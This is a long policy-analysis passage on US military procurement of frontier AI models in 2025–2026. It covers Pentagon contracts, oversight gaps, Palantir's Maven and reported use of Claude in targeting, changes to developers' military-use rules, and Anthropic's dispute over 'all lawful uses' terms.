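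The accord of 29 September was public. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed an agreement to "self-police" AI development. The terms covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

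The accord covers how companies develop AI rather than what the military does with it. It gives Congress and the courts no role, which is a reason for concern, but it is also voluntary and so ties the companies to the government only very loosely. Anthropic signed four days after an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* dates that ruling to 25 September. The White House therefore made an agreement with a company that the Pentagon had shut out, so even if the two belong to one centre of power, they were not acting together.

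### Redactions, audits and testing

Heavy redaction is common in military AI, including in contracts with companies that nobody suspects of merging with the state. The Intercept's lawsuit produced a lot compared with two other cases. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test* describes a records request about research for which the Air Force had paid a generative AI company a little over $100,000. The Air Force responded with many pages that were completely blacked out. The independent researcher Jack Poulson found that the Pentagon had deleted public records of about $200 million in AI surveillance contracts, including a $142 million contract for Project Maven with ECS Federal. His article *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* reports that a defence official justified the deletion by citing national security exceptions in the purchasing regulations.

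Auditors can still have access to a contract that is kept from the public. Federal law requires most prototype agreements worth more than $5 million to include a clause that lets the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, examine the company's records, although the Pentagon can waive it. Ordinary accounting checks are less strict. HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement as exempt from the Cost Accounting Standards, the rules on how contractors calculate the costs they charge to the government. Such an exemption matters little for a fixed-price contract, because the government pays the same amount whatever the company's costs.

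The checks on whether the models work are weaker. In mid-2025, DefenseScoop asked the CDAO how it had vetted the four developers' models before the awards (*Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*). An official replied that the department would assess "opportunities and risks" during the prototype work and was following "risk management practices", then declined to say more. Assessing the models during the trial is defensible, since trials are for testing. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's earlier AI centre, thought the official should have said that the department would work closely with the companies on testing. He wanted the government to see the companies' own results and run its own tests before relying on the models in operations.

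Khlaaf accepted that some experimental contracts need no risk assessment, but argued that these contracts did, because the Pentagon meant them for "critical national security challenges". She also pointed out that the Pentagon had recently halved its operational test office, which Congress created in the 1980s so that someone other than the people buying a weapon would judge whether it worked. Her example of what can go wrong was xAI's model Grok, which praised Hitler in July 2025 after the company changed the model's standing instructions, so a test from the week before would not have caught the problem.

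Shanahan also wanted to know whether the developers had given the Pentagon their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. With the weights, the government could examine a model far more thoroughly than it could by using it. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share them, and the other three companies did not reply. A developer that keeps its weights remains more independent of the state, which counts against fusion, but the buyer then has to rely more on what the seller tells it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers did test new versions of Claude, but neither is an independent tester, and the public cannot see the results.

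The Brennan Center for Justice judged the Biden administration's rules on AI risk inadequate from the start and warned that they might become weaker under Trump. In a March 2026 letter, Senator Mark Warner's office called the Pentagon's new AI strategy "conspicuously silent" on governance and criticised its disregard for legal oversight and testing, but accepted that rapidly adopting commercial AI was a legitimate aim. Warner is a Democrat criticising a Republican administration, but readers of either party can check whether the strategy mentions governance.

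The government can demand information from developers when it wants to. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), citing DefenseScoop, reports that the Pentagon sent its purchasing staff standard contract language in October to enforce Trump's order against "woke AI". Vendors must document that their models are truthful and politically neutral. The White House memo behind this language lets agencies ask some vendors about the filters, hidden instructions and extra training that shape a model's answers, and supports ending a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach.

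Information about filters and hidden instructions would also be useful to anyone testing a model for safety. But the White House memo does not apply to national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable. The rule is therefore weaker for the classified uses that worry critics most than for office software.

### What Congress has asked and done

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator and critic of the Iran war, wrote to Hegseth about the Pentagon's AI contracts in March 2026 and again in July. In the July letter, Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had told Congress only that the eight classified-network agreements allowed all "lawful operational use". She asked ten questions and requested answers by 20 July, in unclassified form as far as possible.

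Answers to several of Warren's questions would help to separate the competing accounts of these contracts. She asked for the full terms of all eight agreements and whether they were identical. Identical terms would suggest that the Pentagon was imposing one standard. She also asked whether it had offered any company terms that it had refused Anthropic. If it had, Anthropic's exclusion would be much harder to explain as a disagreement over terms. There were signs that the terms differed. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reported, citing an anonymous person familiar with the agreement, that one company's agreement called for human oversight when AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously.

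Warren also asked about favouritism. She wanted to know why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model, and whether any official had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr. or people connected to him, though she offered no evidence that anyone had. She also asked what internal tests the Pentagon uses to compare suppliers' models, which an independent tester would want to know first.

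As a senator in the minority, Warren could ask questions but not issue a subpoena. Biddle's article appeared about two months after Warren's deadline, and Goodfriend thought it was the first explicit account of how closely the developers and the Pentagon were working together. Journalists with a lawyer had apparently made more of the terms public than Warren had.

Congress has been slow to pass new law on military AI. The annual defence policy bill is the obvious place for it, and the official summaries of the House and Senate versions both mention AI and Pentagon purchasing. An attempt to bring the Senate version to the floor failed on 14 July 2026, and the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. According to Banner and Backbone, one analyst expects the final bill to slip to early 2027. Until it passes, the limits on how the military uses these models come mostly from existing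 law, the Pentagon's own directives and contracts that Congress has not seen in full.

The November election gives Democrats the committee chairs, which carry the power to issue subpoenas. Kristina Moore, a former congressional investigator, expects inquiries into contracts awarded without competition and into policy on AI and drones. The Pentagon says it held a competition for the 2025 awards, so the 2026 agreements are more likely to be investigated.

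According to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities 'Have Been Entirely Opaque,' Judge Says*, Trump directed federal contractors and their subcontractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their work, and to cooperate with the White House on those requests. The order covers contractors in general, not just AI developers, and a president may reasonably want to know what Congress is asking his suppliers. But a developer that wanted to give Congress its contract would first have to deal with the government, the customer that wrote the contract and decides whether to renew it.

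## Government-only models and the defence firms that deliver them

Even if Congress could read every contract in full, it might not learn whether the military has better AI than everyone else. Coup researchers at Forethought worry about such exclusive access because critics would find it very hard to check a group with much stronger AI than their own. Most of the government products that developers announced in 2025 were ordinary models on approved servers, but a few were not.

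### Secure copies and adjusted models

Hosting a public model on a server that meets government security rules does not change its abilities. Training it further on new examples changes how it behaves and may make it better at some tasks. Developers use similar names for both kinds of model. The table uses the developers' own descriptions, except for Google's, which comes from GSA (2025), and ChatGPT Mil's, which comes from a Pentagon announcement reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

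| Product | Model underneath | What sets the government version apart |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Gov, January 2025 | GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship at the time | An agency can run it in its own Microsoft cloud |
| Claude Gov, June 2025 | Claude models built for national security agencies | Fewer refusals with classified material, and better handling of intelligence documents, some languages and cybersecurity data |
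| xAI for Government, July 2025 | Grok 4, a commercial model | Engineers with security clearances, and custom models for "specific customers" |
| Gemini for Government, August 2025 | Google's commercial Gemini models | A price of $0.47 per agency |
| ChatGPT Mil, August 2026 | ChatGPT | Data stays in the Pentagon's environment, and OpenAI does not train on it |

ChatGPT Gov and Gemini for Government are close to the products that commercial customers can buy. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025) lists many of the same features as its edition for large businesses, and OpenAI's usual usage policies apply. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Gov for federal agency use* (2025) also describes ChatGPT Gov as having the same capabilities as the public model.

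Government users can end up with worse AI tools than the public. The anonymous official found the same work much faster on a private Claude subscription. This seems to conflict with the claim by Cameron Stanley, who runs the CDAO, that the Pentagon's staff now have "real, no-kidding frontier AI algorithms, and the full user experience", as quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*.

Claude Gov comes closest to a model that others cannot have. Anthropic built it only for national security customers and limits access to people who work in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the product as saying that it can run at top-secret level. The best-known change is that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". There is some reason for a public model to treat a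 document marked secret as a leak, but an intelligence analyst is entitled to read it, so reducing those refusals mostly corrects a false alarm. This change is much narrower than the "minimal refusal rates" that the Pentagon wanted from OpenAI, which were not limited to a stated subject.

The improvements in languages and cybersecurity data are gains in ability, but Anthropic's announcement gives no test results, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are large. The claim that the models went through the same safety testing as every other Claude model also comes from the company. Congress and the courts can get a different product, which PYMNTS's *Google Offers Gemini to Government Workers for 47 Cents* calls Claude for Government. A congressional committee checking an intelligence agency's analysis would therefore have a Claude model, but probably one that was worse at reading intercepted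 messages in a rare dialect.

The custom models from OpenAI and xAI are harder to judge. xAI offers to build versions for "specific mission sets", and a model trained for one kind of military mission would be useless to most other customers anyway. Its announcement also calls the whole suite "available first to United States Government customers", but "first" is probably advertising, not a sign that the state gets new models before the public, since the main products it describes are commercial ones.

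### Models too dangerous to sell openly

The difference between customers could become much larger when developers hold back a model because of its capabilities. Anthropic's Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would limit Astra's most powerful cyber tools to a small group.

The Pentagon seems to have used Mythos. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline, cites one unnamed person who said that Pentagon employees used Claude tools, including Mythos, "throughout the whole period of the controversy" with Anthropic. This evidence is thin, but it fits Emil Michael's remark in May that Mythos was a separate matter from the dispute. If the person is right, the Pentagon kept using one of Anthropic's most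 powerful models while telling a court that the company was a danger to its systems.

The other members of such a group matter more than whether it includes a government body. If Astra's restricted tools went only to intelligence agencies, that would be a strong sign of exclusive access. If they also went to the companies that protect banks, hospitals and power grids, the restriction would look like a sensible, ordinary safety measure. The choice of agencies would also matter, because the same skill can be used to repair a weakness or to break in through it. A civilian agency that helps hospitals secure their computers would mostly use it for repair. Cyber Command, which already buys training from OpenAI, also carries out attacks.

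### How many people use GenAI.mil

Most Pentagon staff access these models through GenAI.mil. On the day it launched in December 2025, a pop-up with the words "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on their computers, and staff in at least one Army office wondered whether hackers had sent it. Defense Secretary Hegseth then told every member of the department to start using the platform immediately.

Officials have given several figures for how many did:

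- In February 2026 the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* announced more than one million unique users in two months.
- In June Michael said that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day", according to DefenseScoop (2026).
- On 22 September James Mazol, a deputy to Michael, said that 1.7 million had used the platform, about 500,000 of them "pretty much every day", as Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reported.
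- Two days later Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a still higher figure from another official.

Michael was probably counting everyone who had ever logged in. The last two numbers conflict unless Mazol's was out of date. It may have been, because the Pentagon had already given a figure of 1.7 million on 31 August, when it added ChatGPT and Grok. All the figures come from officials who want to show that the platform is popular. Mazol's count of daily users is the most useful, and equals about one in six of the Pentagon's three million staff.

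Mazol said that when the second Trump administration began, only about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, and they had "homebrew" models from places such as the Air Force's research laboratory. Staff now use commercial products. The CDAO is also moving the data from its own search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents onto the platform, starting with Google's Gemini. An agency that replaces its own tools with a supplier's becomes more dependent on suppliers, even if it can choose among three.

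For now the platform handles unclassified work, and a person familiar with uses at OpenAI described most of that as routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. Mazol said the Pentagon would extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks and to special access programmes, which are open to very few people. Stanley worried most about computing power. "We don't have the capacity," he said, and he wanted staff to use smaller models where those were good enough. If he is right, the owners of the data centres may have more leverage over the Pentagon than any one model developer.

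The Pentagon's oversight staff has not grown with the number of users. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the office for responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 posts in February 2026. Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI, 29 were unfinished in April. A council meant to share good practice did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials blamed other priorities, including writing guidance on generative AI. The vacancies are likely to last because the CDAO is being restructured. This looks more like neglect than a plan to escape scrutiny, and Congress's auditor did find out about it, but it leaves few people inside the Pentagon with the job of noticing misuse.

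### What Palantir, Amazon and Anduril add

Infrastructure for classified work takes time to build. Hays reported that Microsoft had invested in infrastructure for years before it could offer OpenAI's models to the Pentagon even at lower levels of security. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each found a partner instead of building it themselves.

The November 2024 deal between Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon was a way to provide Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Anthropic supplies the model, Amazon the secure cloud it runs on, and Palantir the software that holds the agencies' data and passes some of it to the model. Hays describes Amazon as Anthropic's largest backer and perhaps the Pentagon's largest cloud supplier. The California court found that Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude. Palantir is better placed to know what the model is used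 for, because it operates the software around it.

In December 2024, OpenAI and Anduril said they would work together on defending against drones. Anduril makes sensors, drones and the software that connects them, and has records of earlier drone encounters on which to train a model. OpenAI contributes models and the skill to train them. OpenAI would therefore know what it had helped to build, but Anduril works with the soldiers who use the equipment and would be more likely to hear what happened in the field.

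The May 2025 partnership between Meta and Anduril is for headsets that overlay information on a soldier's view of the battlefield. Meta brings its experience with consumer headsets and its Llama models, and Anduril brings the military software. Because Meta publishes Llama for download, a customer can run it on its own machines without any connection to Meta. Meta would then not see how soldiers used the model and would have to trust the customer to follow its rules.

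In all three partnerships, the defence firm and the military are both closer to the user than the company that trained the model is. This weakens the idea that a developer could steer military decisions through a contract. It also makes it harder for a developer to keep its promises about what its AI will not do.

### Claude inside Maven

Maven, the Pentagon's targeting and intelligence system, shows how far removed a model's use can be from the company that developed it. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that Palantir had integrated Claude into "mission workflows on classified networks".

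According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, which relays the BBC, analysts used Maven to look through satellite images and drone footage. The data then went to Claude and other large language models, which helped identify possible military targets and write one-page reports for senior officers. A model used this way influences which possible targets officers hear about and how the case for attacking them is presented, though it does not fire weapons itself.

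The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude. According to UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*, Pentagon officials say the military used Maven to identify and strike more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. Biddle cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Anthropic's models for work that included "target identification". Unnamed sources also told the BBC that Claude was used in operations against Iran. The evidence for Claude's use is fairly solid, since the two news organisations apparently had separate sources, but neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic has confirmed the details. The use did not necessarily break Hegseth's order, since he had allowed time for a replacement.

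Some of the evidence that Claude was used in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, comes from the US government. Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) reports that administration officials accused Anthropic of endangering the operation through Claude's internal safeguards. The accusation is disputed, but officials would be unlikely to make it if Claude had played no part.

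There is much less evidence for Claude's part in the strike on the Iranian school that Bloomberg asked Amodei about. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* places the school in Minab and cites Bloomberg's count of at least 123 children killed, slightly above Biddle's. Bloomberg reported that Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven's AI. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, called that account inaccurate and said human error was the likely cause, but he deferred to an official report and did not know when it would come out. Palantir sells Maven, so Sankar has an interest in Maven not being blamed.

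Even if Bloomberg is right, Claude may not have been involved, because Maven also contains image-recognition software that could have made a mistake before any language model saw the data. Amodei's statement that he did not know whether Anthropic's tools played a part is therefore believable. It is also troubling, because he had asked for limits on the military use of Claude and could not find out what part, if any, it played in the most notorious strike of the war. Sankar points to the officers, whose report has not appeared, so for now nobody outside the military can say who or what failed.

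Sankar also said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and now takes one person four hours. He has a commercial interest in this figure, and it covers planning rather than final approval. If it is accurate, that person has about 14 seconds per strike. This comes uncomfortably close to Amodei's fear of too few "fingers on the button", because 49 of the people who might once have questioned a target would no longer see the list.

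Palantir says it has since added AI agents to check a stage of the process that the company does not run. That might catch errors, but it would also give Palantir a larger part in choosing targets.

### Who gains when Claude is replaced

Palantir remained on Maven after the Pentagon removed Claude. In an October interview, Palantir's Shyam Sankar said of Claude, "It's already been replaced" (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). He said the change had no effect on operations. Il Foglio names OpenAI as the replacement. Sankar named xAI, OpenAI, Google and open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and argued that an institution should be free to choose its models and switch between them.

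He has a commercial reason to think so, since Palantir does better if models are interchangeable parts of its own product. His argument is still a good one, and it applies just as well to Palantir. The Pentagon would find that switch harder with each year that Maven grows:

| | Maven earlier | Maven more recently |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Thousands at five combatant commands planned under the May 2024 contract | More than 100,000 by September 2026 |
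| Palantir's contract ceiling | Up to $480 million | Nearly $1.3 billion, through 2029 |
| Marine Corps access | Selected units, on the secret network | Every level of the service, from October 2026 |

The early user figure comes from *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024), and the later one from *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The new ceiling comes from the Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*. Il Foglio reports that the Pentagon has set aside $2.3 billion for Maven in 2027, nearly three times the combined ceilings of the four developers' 2025 contracts. Stanley says that Maven has already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. This probably saves money and time, but it leaves fewer systems to fall back on. NATO has also adopted Maven, and some allies use it to share intelligence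 with the United States, so a change of supplier would affect them too.

The government has some protection against dependence on Palantir. It owns the Maven platform and its data, and Palantir runs the platform as a contractor, so in principle the Pentagon could hire someone else. GenAI.mil gives the Pentagon direct access to the developers for office work, and if it reaches the classified networks, analysts could use a language model there without going through Palantir. Anduril is another possible counterweight. In October 2026 it announced an award of up to $1.8 billion for the Army's new command system. But that system uses Palantir's software to manage its data, so the two firms are partners as much as rivals.

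The partnerships therefore spread power among the developers but concentrate it in the firms that connect them to the military, above all Palantir and the cloud companies. The Pentagon could swap one frontier developer's model for another's during a war, which counts against fusion with those developers. Palantir is more worrying because it relies on government revenue far more than the developers do, and the military now plans operations on its software, so each side would struggle without the other. The Pentagon has not replaced Palantir in Maven, but its cloud contracts show that it can add suppliers after starting with one. If a second company could run Maven on the government's own data, that would be good evidence that the dependence is still reversible.

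## How developers rewrote their rules on military use

A developer that cannot watch Palantir or Central Command use its model has to rely on rules it wrote beforehand. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all relaxed theirs between January 2024 and February 2025. Sellers often change their terms, so whether these changes support the fusion account depends on who wanted the new limits and whether the companies could still change them on their own.

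### The wording before and after

In January 2024, The Intercept compared the two versions of OpenAI's policy. Mobile World Live summarised Meta's restrictions on its Llama models, and Anthropic described its exceptions in *Expanding access to Claude for government*. Google's *Our Principles* contains the old list of forbidden areas, and SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted the text that replaced it.

| Developer | Before | After | Still forbidden |
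|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | No use "to harm yourself or others" | Developing or using weapons, injuring people, destroying property |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | One general usage policy, for governments too | Chosen agencies may do "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis" | Designing or using weapons, disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations |
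| Meta, November 2024 | No military, warfare, nuclear or espionage uses | American agencies and their contractors may use Llama for defence | The same uses, for anyone without Meta's permission |
| Google, February 2025 | No technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury", and no surveillance that breaks international norms | "Appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" | No area by name, though work must respect international law and human rights |

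OpenAI's spokesman, Niko Felix, would not tell The Intercept whether the ban on harm covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI, thought the narrower wording left OpenAI free to support military operations as long as it did not develop weapons in a strict sense. Eleven months later, OpenAI partnered with Anduril on drone defence. Whether the partnership broke the new rule depends on how strictly weapons development is defined.

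Anthropic's exception was much narrower. It named one activity and gave examples, such as exposing sabotage campaigns and warning of military action early enough for diplomacy to prevent it. It applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, the second level on Anthropic's scale of how dangerous a model could be.

Google's *Responsible AI* (2025) no longer includes the specific bans on weapons and surveillance, two of the four forbidden areas on the company's old list. The other two remain as tests for every project. The benefits must substantially outweigh the risks, and the work must respect international law and human rights. An engineer who objected to a targeting project could once have cited a specific ban, but would now have to win an argument about risks and benefits.

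Google and OpenAI did not draw attention to what they had removed. Senator Markey's office complained that Google's announcement never directly mentioned the deleted promises. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still describes the January 2024 revision as making the rules "clearer", without mentioning the military. The companies probably expected criticism, which gave them a reason to be discreet whether or not the government had asked for the changes.

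### The customers were already there

OpenAI at first said it wanted a more readable policy, then added that it was working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A spokesperson told Verdict it was "not clear" whether the old policy allowed such work. Anthropic said it was adapting its terms to the missions and legal powers of governments. Meta and Google both cited international competition. Writing for Meta, Clegg (2024) argued in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that the world would settle on an open-source standard for AI, and that an American standard would be better than a Chinese one. Google wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development".

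| Developer | Government work when the rule changed | Next large deal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity tools with DARPA | Pentagon contract, June 2025 | 17 months |
| Anthropic | Claude on sale to intelligence agencies, announced with the exceptions | Pentagon contract, July 2025 | 13 months |
| Meta | Contractors already building on Llama | Headsets with Anduril, May 2025 | 6 months |
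| Google | A share of the Pentagon's 2022 cloud contract | Pentagon contract, July 2025 | 5 months |

The second column is more revealing than the last, which measures the time to each company's next large deal. By its own account, OpenAI had the customer before its policy clearly allowed the work. Clegg's announcement named 14 partner companies, and Lockheed Martin had already built Llama into its own AI development system. Meta must have agreed to some of this work before it told the public, unless its partners were ignoring its terms.

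Developers mostly changed their rules on military use to match what their customers wanted, which is awkward for companies that had presented those rules as matters of principle. According to Tillipman's account of government purchasing, commercial sellers behave this way.

### What staff protests achieved

Google employees' revolt over Project Maven in 2018 showed that they could change the company's military policy as well as end a contract. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that dozens resigned in May. According to Hays, chief executive Sundar Pichai cancelled a holiday to reassure employees. In June, the company published its list of forbidden areas.

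The protest achieved less than people sometimes claim. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reported that Google still intended to work with the military on things like veterans' health care and search and rescue. The pledge lasted about six years and eight months, and Google won its share of the Pentagon's cloud contract during that time.

Hays attributes the weaker resistance since then partly to post-pandemic layoffs, which made employees more cautious about protesting. She also describes a change of mood among executives and investors, which one venture capitalist traced to "American Dynamism", an essay by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that presented defence work as patriotic. These impressions from journalists and investors don't show how many engineers had changed their minds, and people who fear for their jobs may stay quiet about work they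 still oppose.

Staff opinion matters to power concentration even if it has little to do with fusion. When a company's staff no longer dare to object, the company loses a check on its military work without the government having to do anything.

### Weighing the explanations

Competition with China does not explain the timing of the changes well, though it is the reason that sounds best in public. China published its national AI plan in July 2017, and Google still made its weapons pledge eleven months later. By 2025 the rivalry had sharpened, and language models had made AI useful for far more military tasks. But OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention China when they explained their changes, so competition with China was at most one reason among several.

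Revenue explains more of the change. Erica Brescia, an investor in AI companies, told Hays that defence contracts offer "long-term opportunities for growth and market defensibility", meaning protection against competitors. A former Pentagon official said some contractors want to stay out of "the kill chain", the steps that lead to an attack, but their doubts sometimes fade once they see the money. "Once you get in, you want to expand," the official said. The sums were tiny compared with the developers' other income, but companies often accept small contracts in the hope of larger ones. Revenue explains Meta's decision less well because Meta gives Llama away. It would gain mainly from having more people build on its models, which Clegg also recommended in his argument about a standard.

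Some of the old rules were too broad. A ban on all "military and warfare" use could have stopped OpenAI from helping DARPA to secure open-source software, and Meta's terms would have stopped Oracle from summarising aircraft maintenance documents. A narrow exception, like the one Anthropic wrote, would have been enough to fix this. Meta went further, since its partner Scale AI was adapting Llama for tasks that included "identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". Overly broad rules hardly explain Google's change, because its old pledge already allowed defensive and medical work.

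Government pressure is the explanation that would matter most to the fusion account, but there is little evidence of it before 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all changed their rules while Joe Biden was president. His Pentagon was interested in AI but wary of it. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, said in November 2023 that most AI on offer was not yet "technically mature enough" to meet the department's ethical principles. An official with those doubts had little reason to force a developer to sell.

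Google is the most suspicious case. Fortune (2025), carrying an AFP report, noted that Google revised its principles a few weeks after Pichai attended Trump's inauguration. Google was also the last of the four developers to revise its rules, and by then its rivals had been free to seek defence work for months. Both the new administration and competition from rivals would have given Google a reason to change, so the timing doesn't show how much each mattered.

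Pressure on developers' limits became more visible later in 2025. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, citing Semafor, reported that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's rules on surveillance and that the administration was annoyed. Anthropic kept the rules. A developer could still refuse an irritated customer at that point, which fits routine procurement or a contest for control better than it fits fusion.

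### Why four changes might tell more than one

One company dropping a blanket ban on military use is weak evidence of power concentration, since any firm that wanted a large new customer would probably do the same. Four rivals changing their rules within thirteen months could be better evidence, because explanations specific to one company, such as tidying up a badly written policy, are unlikely to apply to all four by chance. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, treated Meta's and Anthropic's moves towards defence in late 2024 as a single story.

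In the invented example used earlier, the military sales office moved someone's belief in fusion from 20% to about 22%. Four independent rule changes of that strength would raise it to about 29%. Even that modest shift is an overestimate, because the changes were not independent. Once OpenAI could sell to the Pentagon, its competitors had a commercial reason to follow.

Either the market or the state could have caused all four changes, and the wording gives some evidence of which. If officials had dictated the new rules, they would probably resemble each other. But OpenAI deleted a phrase, Anthropic added a carefully limited exception, Meta gave permission to named partners and Google replaced its prohibitions with general principles. The companies seem to have solved the same commercial problem separately. The 2026 agreements, in which eight companies accepted "lawful operational use", are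 much closer to what a single author would write.

### The rules at the end of 2026

OpenAI's public policy has become stricter in one respect since January 2024. The version effective from 20 November 2026 bans "weapons development, procurement, or use", as well as national security and intelligence work that OpenAI has not reviewed and approved. OpenAI can grant exceptions to chosen partners. Ordinary ChatGPT users therefore have less freedom than the Pentagon, whose uses depend on terms the public cannot read.

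The principles behind those exceptions rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without "appropriate human judgment", and uses that evade the law or oversight. They do not rule out offensive operations or targeting, though OpenAI promises closer scrutiny of systems that automate much of the targeting process.

OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons looks softer than it did. In February 2026 its red lines included "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". By July it had adopted principles opposing systems that select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization". Under those principles, a person need not decide on each action, provided that people choose the type of target and limit the area and duration. A drone that hunted for targets within such limits would be an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. In September OpenAI's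 spokesman told Biddle that the signed Pentagon agreement still had the February limit, so the contract may be stricter than the principles.

OpenAI compares how it applies the principles to common law, in which decisions on particular cases gradually become precedents. Unlike courts, which publish their judgments, OpenAI promises only to share its precedents within the company, subject to secrecy rules. It also accepts that it may have little visibility in highly sensitive settings and wants government overseers to do the checking there. That is reasonable if those overseers have enough staff, but the Pentagon's responsible AI office did not.

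Anthropic's public rules are stricter still. Its *Usage Policy*, which the tracking service ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, bans software for operating weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". The kinds of tracking it forbids include "battlefield management", facial recognition and predictive policing. The policy also allows Anthropic to sign government contracts with different limits if the company judges the safeguards adequate.

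Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) says the company chooses those customers by considering an agency's legal powers, its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, and how much independent and democratic oversight it faces. The version of 16 March 2026 also lists domestic surveillance among the uses that remain banned, which the June 2024 announcement had not done.

The military used Claude to help identify targets in Iran, which the wording of Anthropic's present policy would forbid without an exception. The court found that the contract banned mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, so the Pentagon's terms presumably permitted much that Anthropic's public rules prohibit. The company's website would therefore have given readers the wrong idea of its military work. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, similarly complained to Biddle that the developers were advertising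 red lines on autonomous weapons after signing contracts to refine models for "autonomous systems". That phrase could include software agents and unarmed vehicles, so it doesn't prove that any developer crossed a red line.

A public policy can still constrain what a company signs. In May 2026 Google accepted the Pentagon's terms allowing "lawful operational use", which would have been very hard to reconcile with the public promise in its 2018 list, since many weapons that injure people are lawful. Removing the list in February 2025 did not commit Google to those terms, but it made them much easier to accept.

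## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

The Pentagon proposed much the same terms to Anthropic months before Google and seven other companies accepted "lawful operational use", and Anthropic refused them. Two lawsuits followed and made public emails and memos that would normally have stayed private. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the fullest account in August 2026, when it set out the undisputed facts. Judge Rita Lin sided with Anthropic on most points, but an appeals court in Washington later interpreted some of the same events differently.

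### From office software to an ultimatum

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, an office software platform. The Pentagon said that Anthropic would first have to remove every limit on use and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic's rules for the military already allowed some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The company agreed to drop the remaining limits except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

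Hegseth made the demand general policy on 9 January 2026. In his AI strategy, he ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services, under a heading that contrasted "Hard-Nosed Realism" with "Utopian Idealism". Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a department-wide rule, which was probably harder to grant than a special clause would have been the previous autumn.

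Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses from early December to early March. Amodei's arguments were mostly technical. He doubted Claude's reliability in weapons and wrote that in domestic surveillance it might gather more about Americans than its user intended. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic also said that giving up the two limits would go against its founding purpose, an objection that no improvement in Claude would have removed.

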